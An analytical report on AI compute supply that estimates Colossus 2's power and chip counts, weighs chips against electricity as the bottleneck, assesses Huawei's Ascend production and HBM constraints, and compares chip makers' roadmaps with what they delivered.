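A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. The GB300 result is another reason to doubt Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kilowatts of site power per Rubin GPU.

### Colossus 2, step by step

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in the database. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* combines satellite images with chip counts from SpaceX's S-1, the document that a US company files before selling shares to the public.

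1. **Cooling.** An image from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI thought could support 200 megawatts.
2. **First cluster.** By late October, gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi looked connected. The S-1 lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 GPUs with 210 megawatts of server power. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 239 megawatts of IT power.
3. **Computing power.** Each GPU counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the cluster had 278,000.
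4. **Expansion.** SpaceX listed a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s, then a further phase of at least 220,000. Epoch AI believes both were running by June 2026, for a total of 440,000 GPUs, 946 megawatts of IT power and 1.11 million H100-equivalents.
5. **Latest estimate.** In late November, Epoch AI raised its figures to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The increase corresponds to about 144,000 more GPUs.

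The IT power estimate alone, if wrong by up to a factor of 1.4, would put the site between 1.05 and 2.1 million H100-equivalents. The disclosed chip counts narrow the range to between 1.37 and 1.62 million, if they are right and only the latest addition is uncertain by a factor of 1.4. But SpaceX described the 220,000-GPU phase as its next expansion, and Epoch AI inferred from cooling and power equipment that it had been completed. Epoch AI's June estimates from that equipment were about 850 megawatts for cooling and 900 for power supply, both below the 946 megawatts it adopted.

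Satellite images can also help test public claims. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Musk had announced a gigawatt at the site when Epoch AI could find only about 350 megawatts of cooling. By Epoch AI's current figures, the site's IT power passed a gigawatt between June and November 2026.

Epoch AI estimated the power of the older Colossus 1 site at 340 megawatts. A May 2026 statement from Anthropic, which was renting the whole site, supported this estimate, giving figures of more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs.

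Power alone is a poor guide to computing power, because chips differ so much:

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

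Amazon's New Carlisle site has more electrical power than Abilene but 20% less computing power, because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, China, has only about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from estimates of what the owner had bought a quarter earlier.

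### Can the chips that were sold be found?

Epoch AI has located a growing share of the chips it counts as sold. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered, or 17%. By March 2026, Epoch AI had found 5.2 million in operation out of 20.2 million sold, or 26%. The share reached 44% in September and 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

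Much of this increase came from adding sites to the database, so owners did not necessarily switch on idle chips at the same rate. Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, many data centres under 100 megawatts are hard to find, and some chips are still in transit or waiting for installation, so the remaining 54% does not consist of missing chips.

Power needs give another rough check. Nvidia sold about 1.6 million GB300s in the quarter to October 2026, if the earlier estimate is right. At 2.7 to 3.2 kilowatts each, they would need 4.4 to 5.2 gigawatts of site power, and the Rubins sold that quarter would need at least 0.7 gigawatts more. If the 20.4 gigawatts in the database support 46% of the world's AI computing power, and the rest needs about as much power per unit of computing power, the world total is about 44 gigawatts. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky,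 2026) reports that the power needs of AI data centres have roughly doubled every year. At that rate, the world would have added about 7 gigawatts in the latest quarter, enough for Nvidia's chips and some from other companies.

The two results are compatible, but the confidence interval for coverage alone puts the addition between 4 and 11 gigawatts. A million GB300s sitting in warehouses would need only about 3 gigawatts to run, so this check could easily miss them. Developers had announced nearly 600 projects with over 30 gigawatts for 2026, but SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, expected only about 200, with around 10 gigawatts, to open. Unless SynMax's count leaves out many sites, for example those abroad, many chips will have to wait for power.

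Satellite images show a site's cooling and electrical equipment, but not whether its racks contain chips. The evidence is strongest where a company has also disclosed its chip count.

### How long a gigawatt takes to build

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from permits or the first visible land clearing. It normally assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior and install racks, but it assumes a later date if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place. High-resolution images are infrequent, so the dates are approximate.

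Developers can build gigawatt sites in two years or less, according to Epoch AI (2025). Crusoe planned to bring Abilene to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began. At Colossus 2, workers started clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025. The first cluster was running within eight months, and the site had 946 megawatts of IT power within 16 months. Colossus 1 reportedly took 122 days to build, though its first phase was much smaller, at about 140 megawatts.

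The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

Developers can meet these schedules partly because they do not always wait for grid power. When Colossus 1 opened, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

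### Is power or chip supply the limit?

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit AI training before chip manufacturing did. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, called electricity the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. Microsoft's concern about energy in late 2025 is consistent with this view.

Before connecting a large new user or power plant, a grid operator has to study the effect on the network and plan any upgrades. Works in Progress reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts.

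However, the Texas queue greatly overstates real demand. Developers submit requests before they have customers, and some apply in several places for a single project. Across US grids, developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they made since 2000. Speculative requests still take time to study, which delays the real ones.

Developers who generate power on site avoid the queue, but they may have to wait for gas turbines, which have a backlog of orders, according to Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially*. Turbines also pollute the air. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels near Colossus 1 spiked after xAI installed turbines there, and Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that SpaceXAI's gas plant now faces a federal lawsuit under the Clean Air Act.

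The argument that chips are the bottleneck rests mainly on statements from early 2026, collected by CNAS. In January, TSMC's C.C. Wei said the bottleneck was his company's wafer supply, "not the power consumption", and that customers had asked him to solve the silicon shortage first. Chipmakers can gain from talk of scarcity, so statements from buyers are stronger evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. In March, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the bottleneck was memory and had been power in the past. CNAS agrees that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, so it disagrees with CSIS less than the titles of their papers suggest.

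Costs and construction times also suggest that chips are a tighter limit than power. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking. A company with that much equipment ready to install can afford to pay heavily for turbines or batteries. It can also build the site in about two years, while a new chip factory takes two to four. Paying more cannot speed up chip deliveries as easily, because most output is already committed.

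Chips were therefore probably the tighter limit for the industry as a whole in 2026, but power was still nearly as limiting. In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described US grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening constraints. CNAS notes that executives who call chips the bottleneck are already counting on data centres abroad. If the US restricted chip exports to its allies, those sites would be harder to use, and the supply of powered buildings could become the limit again.

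Whether chips or power limits a company also depends on what it has already secured. SpaceXAI built its own power supply, and Musk said in February 2026 that it would take as many chips as its suppliers would provide. Google, which had asked TSMC for more capacity too late, was short of chips. A company with large chip orders but delayed grid connections would be short of power.

Companies order chips and power years ahead, so expecting a shortage of one can help cause a shortage of the other. Suppose a company expects only 1 gigawatt of site power in 2028. It orders about 340,000 GB300s, the most it could run, and TSMC sees no reason to expand capacity for more. If the utility then delivers 1.5 gigawatts, the company could use another 170,000 GPUs, but other customers have taken TSMC's capacity. CNAS describes this effect for companies that expect to be short of power. The reverse can also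 happen if a company that expects few chips delays its grid application and then does not have enough power to run them when supply improves.

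## Conflicting evidence on Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI accelerators, publishes specifications for its Ascend chips but not how many it makes. Much of its 2025 output contained foreign parts, some bought through a front company and some stockpiled before US export controls took effect. Outsiders have had to estimate its production from teardowns, leaked sales plans, price quotes and satellite images, each misleading on its own.

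### Specifications beside Nvidia's

Huawei's main chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. That September, Huawei announced the 950 series, with the 950PR due in early 2026 and the 950DT in the last quarter of that year. The table compares the 910C and 950DT with Nvidia's chips of the same years, using dense rates in TFLOP/s. The 950DT's figures come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and the 910C's 16-bit rate is calculated from its H100-equivalent value.

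| | Ascend 910C (2025) | Nvidia GB300 (2025) | Ascend 950DT (2026) | Nvidia Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 750 | 2,500 | not listed | 4,000 |
| 8-bit | – | 5,000 | 1,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit | – | 15,000 | 2,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 278 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 8 | 4 | 19.2 (22 at launch) |

Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950DT at 8 and 4 bits. Its memory bandwidth is only 5.5 times as high by Nvidia's launch figure, or 4.8 times by the lower figure Nvidia now lists, so the gap is smaller for generating text.

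Huawei's 950 does about a third more operations per second in its 8-bit mode than the older 910C does at 16 bits. However, Epoch AI counts a 950 as about 0.5 H100s and a 910C as 0.76, because it compares the two chips with different H100 rates. It compares the 950 with the H100's 8-bit rate. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100's 16-bit rate, which is half the 8-bit rate.

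Huawei probably gave up some speed to make the 950 easier to manufacture. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes the 950, uses a 7-nanometre-class process on which many dies fail. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 18% of the larger ones. Since more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, each wafer would produce over three times as many good dies. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate of 26% for SMIC's 7-nanometre yield.

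Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs. The system's peak 16-bit computing speed is about 1.6 times that of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack, but it uses about four times the power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

A competitive system is little evidence of high production volume, however. SemiAnalysis put 2025 production of the 910C at 653,000 units, enough for about 1,700 of these systems. Together, those systems would have the peak 16-bit performance of roughly 200,000 Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million GPUs that year.

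### Whose parts are inside

A teardown of the 910C found logic dies made by TSMC, and HBM made by Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a front company in 2024, despite US export controls. The teardown cannot show how many 910Cs beyond those examined contain the same parts.

SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the older, single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. It also estimated production of 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. If every chip other than the 910Cs had one die, Huawei needed about 2 million dies for both years, before packaging losses. The TSMC stockpile could have supplied all of them, so Ascend production through 2025 is weak evidence of what SMIC can make.

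### From 200,000 to 1.5 million chips

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend production in 2025 differed fourfold. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The Council on Foreign Relations treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption.

| Source | Year | Ascend chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
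| US Commerce Department | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Production capacity |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 | Stockpiled TSMC dies and SMIC's output |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Partly other analysts' counts |
| Wall Street Journal | 2026 | 1.5 million | Huawei's expected shipments |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Supply of each type of memory |

Later price and revenue reports support the higher figures for 2025. Huawei's AI processors brought in $7.5 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If Huawei had sold only 200,000 chips, the average price would have been $37,500. But a 910C board cost about 90,000 yuan (roughly $13,500) at the start of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. At that price, $7.5 billion would buy about 550,000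 boards. Kessler's figure may have included only what SMIC could produce and left out the stockpile.

Huawei has since reported, in *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), that customers had deployed over 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems, which hold up to 384 Ascend 910Cs each. If all were full size, they would contain at least 384,000 chips. But some may be smaller, and the count includes deployments through September 2026.

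Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is less certain. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue, based on orders received. At January prices, the 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs in the estimate would bring in about $12.5 billion, before counting the 320,000 950DTs it also includes. Huawei keeps some chips for its own data centres and may give large customers discounts, which could explain the difference, but it may also make fewer chips than planned.

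### Where the memory comes from

HBM is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI therefore built its 2026 estimate from the memory available for each chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is probably not HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC |
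| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Huawei uses its own names for the memory in the 950 series and does not disclose who makes it. Epoch AI inferred the 950PR's memory type partly from a purported photograph, in which the modules sit too far from the logic dies to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR has half the 910C's bandwidth, and Huawei designed it for reading prompts, where arithmetic speed matters more than bandwidth. Huawei reserves HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipped in 2026 will have 96 gigabytes of memory, not the 144 that Huawei advertises for the larger version.

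The 910C estimate depends on how much of the stockpile is left:

1. Chinese companies had about 13 million HBM stacks when US controls took effect. If 80% went to Huawei, it had 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. With a packaging yield of 80%, these used 7.6 million stacks.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs at the same yield.
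4. HBM smuggled in 2025 adds about 150,000 chips, for a total of 430,000.

A small change in yield has a large effect because it changes both how many stacks Huawei has already used and how many chips it can make from the rest. The stockpile would support about 150,000 more 910Cs at a 70% yield and about 410,000 more at 90%.

The smuggling estimate is even weaker. Analysts suspect two Samsung distributors of selling restricted HBM to China, so Epoch AI treats their unusually high revenue as proceeds from smuggling and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate how much memory they sold. The Standard reports that Chinese buyers on the grey market typically pay several times the price elsewhere. If the distributors themselves charged $45 per gigabyte, their revenue would imply a third as much memory, enough for about 27,000 950DTs instead of 80,000.

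HBM supply was still tight in late 2026. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a report by The Information that Huawei had told some clients to find their own HBM and that smugglers were bringing it in through Hong Kong, using decoy processors. By September, the quoted price of a 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT matched Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, it offers about half as much.

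### Horinger from above

Satellite images provide evidence of how many of Huawei's chips are running. Huawei has a large campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power for Epoch AI:

1. **Choosing buildings.** The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye excluded them. Four finished buildings with dense cooling were left.
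2. **Power.** The cooling equipment on the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power. As a check, Epoch AI compared this with the capacity of the substation, 304 megawatts, and of the backup generators, 230 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.
3. **Operation.** Vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghost images of moving fans suggested that three buildings were running. Epoch AI also multiplied their capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area, which gave 170 megawatts.
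4. **Chips.** Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contained the mix of chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power when Epoch AI published the study in November 2026. Later that month, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowered the share to 5.5%. A fourth Horinger building, expected to open in late December, would bring the share back to about 7%.

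Cottier and Bye attribute the gap to China's chips rather than its energy supply, which is abundant. In a rough breakdown of the original comparison's figures, Colossus 2 had 5.6 times as much IT power as Horinger and 2.5 times as much computing power per megawatt, for a 14-fold gap overall. The difference per megawatt comes directly from the chips. The difference in power is harder to explain because satellite images cannot show whether Huawei would have built a larger site with more chips. The 76% occupancy suggests that rack space was not scarce, but that figure covers the whole area, not just Huawei's campus.

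The study can't independently confirm Huawei's production, because its chip mix comes from the same sales estimates, but it does offer a plausibility check. By August 2026, Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold, a believable share for one of China's largest AI data centres. Two others, in Ulanqab and Wuhu, may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

### What the chips do in use

In December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is better evidence of usable performance than a datasheet, because customers depend on the service. But "substantial" is vague, and the statement doesn't show how many chips the traffic needs.

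DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT production for 2026, and the chips would provide about as much peak computing power as Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and currently has no plans to train models on them. When it tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascends, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers and went back to Nvidia.

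Huawei says tests of the 950DT for training have gone well, and it expects many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* notes that Huawei's largest planned 950 system has 8,192 accelerators, but the one it showed in July 2026 had 1,024. Huawei can't guarantee full bandwidth between every pair of chips even in the full-size system, so performance depends on software that keeps most communication between neighbouring chips.

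Software differences make it hard to estimate useful work from a chip count. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which Nvidia's GB300 produced 1,920 tokens per second with one program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI expects the real performance gap to be wider than specifications suggest. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that one Nvidia Blackwell has the usable performance of roughly 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950s, which is close to the fivefold gap in peak 8-bit speed.

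### Constrained for years, or catching up?

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's full report gives 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even if CXMT more than triples the wafers it uses for HBM between the end of 2026 and 2028. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM would shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Huawei's output would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 if measured by memory bandwidth.

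The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The case that China is catching up relies more on systems and planned factories. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported in 2025 that a Huawei executive believed Chinese chip companies had largely overcome US restrictions. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that China does not need to match Nvidia's chips if it can combine enough weaker ones into effective systems. SMIC aims to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. Huawei has brought forward the 950DT's successor, the 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. The 960DT's bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second would be slightly higher than the GB300's.

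Many of these are still plans. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that stories about China's lead in AI often present ambitions as achievements. More logic wafers would not help much while memory is the limit. Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not meet domestic demand. The evidence therefore suggests that a large gap in total computing power will persist until at least 2028. China could still narrow the gap in running models, where bandwidth matters more and DeepSeek already uses Ascends.

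Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, so production in 2027 will be clearer evidence of how much HBM Huawei can get from other sources. If Huawei still makes large numbers of HBM-based chips that year, either CXMT is expanding faster than analysts think or smuggling is much larger than they estimate.

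## Chip makers' roadmaps and what was delivered

Huawei's plans for the 960DT come from a roadmap, a public schedule that gives a release date and a few specifications for each future chip. Roadmaps are often the only evidence about hardware that doesn't exist yet, but they are predictions by companies that benefit when people believe them. Comparing old roadmaps with what the companies later delivered helps show how reliable they are.

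### Promised and shipped

The table covers nine chips. Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips, so their delivery date is when cloud customers could use them. For Microsoft, it is when the chip was running in the company's own data centres. The promised memory figures come from each chip's first detailed announcement.

| Chip | First announced | Promised for | Delivered in volume | Memory promised | Memory shipped |
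|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | March 2022 | Third quarter of 2022 | From October 2022 | 80 GB, 3 TB/s | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia GB200 | March 2024 | Late 2024 | Chips by January 2025, racks by spring | 192 GB, 8 TB/s | 186 GB, 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | June 2024 | 2026, later second half of 2026 | August to October 2026 | 288 GB, 13 TB/s | 288 GB, 19.2 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | June 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Chips in late 2024, servers in early 2025 | 288 GB, 6 TB/s | 256 GB, 6 TB/s |
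| AMD MI455X | June 2024 | 2026 | Launched July 2026, volume unclear | 432 GB, 19.6 TB/s | 432 GB, 23.3 TB/s |
| Google Ironwood | April 2025 | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | 192 GB, 7.2 TB/s | 192 GiB, 7.4 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2024 | Late 2025 | December 2025 | not given | 144 GiB, 4.9 TB/s |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | January 2026 | 2025, according to press reports | January 2026 | not given | 216 GB, 7 TB/s |
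| Intel Falcon Shores | February 2022 | 2024, later 2025 | Cancelled | not given | – |

Intel first described Falcon Shores as a combined CPU and GPU. In 2023 it dropped the CPU and moved the release to 2025. In January 2025 it said it would use the chip only for internal testing, so any forecast of 2025 supply that included Falcon Shores would have counted chips that customers never received.

Most of the other chips arrived roughly when promised, but the promises were often easy to keep. A chip promised for "2026" is on time even if it ships in December. Google and Amazon also announce their chips late in development, when less can go wrong.

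A chip can also launch on schedule and still reach customers late. SemiAnalysis reported that production and adoption of AMD's MI455X might slip, which AMD denied, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. AMD launched Helios, its rack for the chip, in July 2026, within the promised half-year. But the launch does not show how many racks customers have running, which was part of what SemiAnalysis had questioned.

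### Blackwell's design flaw and its racks

When Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, it said products would be available later that year. In May, Jensen Huang told investors that shipments would start in the second quarter and increase in the third, and that customers would have data centres running in the fourth.

In early August, The Information reported that Nvidia had warned Microsoft and another cloud company that a design flaw would delay the chip by at least three months. Later that month, Nvidia told investors it had changed the mask used to print the chip to improve the yield, or share of usable chips. Huang said in October that the chips had worked but the yield had been too low, and that the fault was entirely Nvidia's. Even a small mask change takes months because TSMC has to make new wafers.

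Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025. By then the chips were shipping in volume, about one or two quarters later than chief executive Jensen Huang had said in May 2024.

Nvidia's main product was a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs. In November 2024, The Information reported that the racks were overheating and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design several times. In January 2025, it reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that suppliers had fixed the overheating, along with coolant leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. That month, Nvidia said its largest cloud customers were each installing an average of nearly 1,000 racks a week.

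Customers therefore could not install racks in large numbers until about 14 months after the announcement. Sales figures for the winter of 2024–25 overstated how much Blackwell capacity was ready to use.

Nvidia planned a new circuit board for the next version, the GB300, but it caused "significant complications" for suppliers, according to Wccftech. Nvidia reportedly went back to the older board, and the GB300 shipped in the second half of 2025 as promised.

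### Rubin arrived on time, with different figures

In June 2024, Huang put Rubin on the roadmap for 2026. In March 2025, Nvidia narrowed the date to the second half of 2026 and gave the first detailed specifications, which Wccftech lists. That autumn, Huang said Nvidia would deliver Rubin in about the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia hints at early Vera Rubin launch* (2025).

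Nvidia kept to that schedule. The Vera Rubin platform earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026. In May, Nvidia had expected only the first shipments in the third quarter and higher volume in the fourth, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*. Tom's Hardware reports that large cloud companies needed about a month to bring the systems into production, half the time they needed for the first Blackwell racks.

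Nvidia called Rubin's ramp the fastest in its history, as it had Blackwell's. Rubin brought in almost twice as much in its first quarter as Blackwell's $11 billion. But Rubin made up only about 19% of data centre revenue in its first big quarter, compared with about 31% for Blackwell, so it has replaced older products more slowly.

While the date held, the rack's name and the chip's bandwidth changed:

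| Date | Rack name | Memory bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | NVL144 | 13 TB/s |
| September 2025 | NVL144 | 20.5 TB/s |
| January 2026 | NVL72 | 22 TB/s |
| September 2026 | NVL72 | 19.2 TB/s |

Nvidia changed the name because it went back to counting packages instead of dies, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* confirms.

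The bandwidth history comes from TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) says Nvidia raised the January figure to stay ahead of AMD's MI455X. To reach the higher figure, Nvidia needed memory that ran well above the industry standard of 8 gigabits per second per connection. AMD used 12 memory stacks instead of eight, so it could exceed Nvidia's bandwidth with memory slightly slower than the standard.

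Nvidia made the September cut by editing its product page, without an announcement. TechRadar reports that archived copies show the edit was made between 1 and 11 September, just before production shipments were due to begin. Nvidia also lowered the speed of the links between GPUs by 17%. It cut the eight-GPU server version more, reducing memory bandwidth by 26% and memory from 2.3 to 2 terabytes. A forecast based on the March 2025 bandwidth would have been about a third too low, and one based on the January 2026 figure would have been 15% too high.

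Rubin's arithmetic specifications changed much less. In March 2025 Nvidia promised 3.6 exaFLOPS per rack for 4-bit inference and 1.2 exaFLOPS for 8-bit training. It now lists 3.6 and 1.26 exaFLOPS.

Nvidia's statements about production were harder to interpret. Huang said in January 2026 that Rubin was in "full production", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* (2026), but Tom's Hardware also reported that Nvidia didn't ship the first customer samples until February. Huang used the phrase again in June, when Nvidia was still promising production shipments for the autumn. The phrase may have been accurate for the wafers, which spend months in the factory, but a reader could easily have assumed that customers would receive racks that winter.

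### What the roadmaps promise now

Nvidia's chips for 2027 and 2028 are still promises, and several changed during 2026:

| Nvidia chip | Promised for | Main promises | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Four dies, 1 TB of HBM4E | Reports of two dies, less memory and a rack delayed to 2028 |
| Rubin CPX | End of 2026 | 128 GB of cheaper graphics memory | Missing from the March roadmap, reportedly revived for early 2027 with 288 GB of HBM4 |
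| Rubin HPC | 2028 | More than 50,000 processing cores | Added in November |
| Feynman | 2028 | Stacked dies, custom HBM | Paired with a new CPU, Rosa |

Rubin Ultra has changed the most. CRN's *10 Big Nvidia GTC 2025 Announcements* (2025) lists a rack called NVL576, with four dies per package, for the second half of 2027. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026) reports that Nvidia still showed the chip with a terabyte of memory in March 2026. Ohara (2026) points out in *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相* that by June the chip was missing from the roadmap slide in Huang's keynote. Citing unnamed sources, Ohara says two successive prototypes failed because their packages warped and the wiring came loose.

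Nvidia has used the name NVL576 for two different systems. The 2025 version had 576 dies in 144 packages. The version shown in March 2026 joins eight racks of 72 ordinary Rubin packages each, for a total of 576 packages and 1,152 dies. A forecast that applied the old definition to the new system would count only half its dies.

Memory for Rubin Ultra is also in doubt. The Information reported that Nvidia has tested versions with 192 or 256 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Halving the dies would by itself reduce the promised terabyte to about 500 gigabytes. The tested versions have half of that or less, and both have less than today's Rubin. Nvidia reportedly tested them because memory makers cannot supply enough HBM4E, the faster type it had planned to use. Nvidia has not announced a final configuration.

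Nvidia planned to put Rubin Ultra in its Kyber rack, but circuit board problems reportedly delayed the rack to 2028. The Decoder reports that Nvidia also scrapped an alternative that joined two 72-GPU racks, a decision Tom's Hardware attributes to customer objections. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* concludes that Nvidia has no proven way to build larger systems from its most powerful chips. Nvidia could still sell Rubin Ultra in its current type of rack, so the Kyber delay would not necessarily delay the chip.

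Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* that Nvidia had postponed Rubin CPX, a chip designed for reading prompts, to the Feynman generation in favour of Groq's chips. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) later cited the supply chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who expects CPX in the first quarter of 2027. Unlike the original, the new version would use HBM, so it would compete with Rubin for the scarcest component.

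Nvidia's new Rubin HPC GPU is for scientific work. An ordinary Rubin has 28,672 CUDA cores, and Nvidia says the new chip will have a record number. *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) therefore suggests that it may have four dies, like the original Rubin Ultra. That would mean Nvidia expects to have a working four-die design by 2028.

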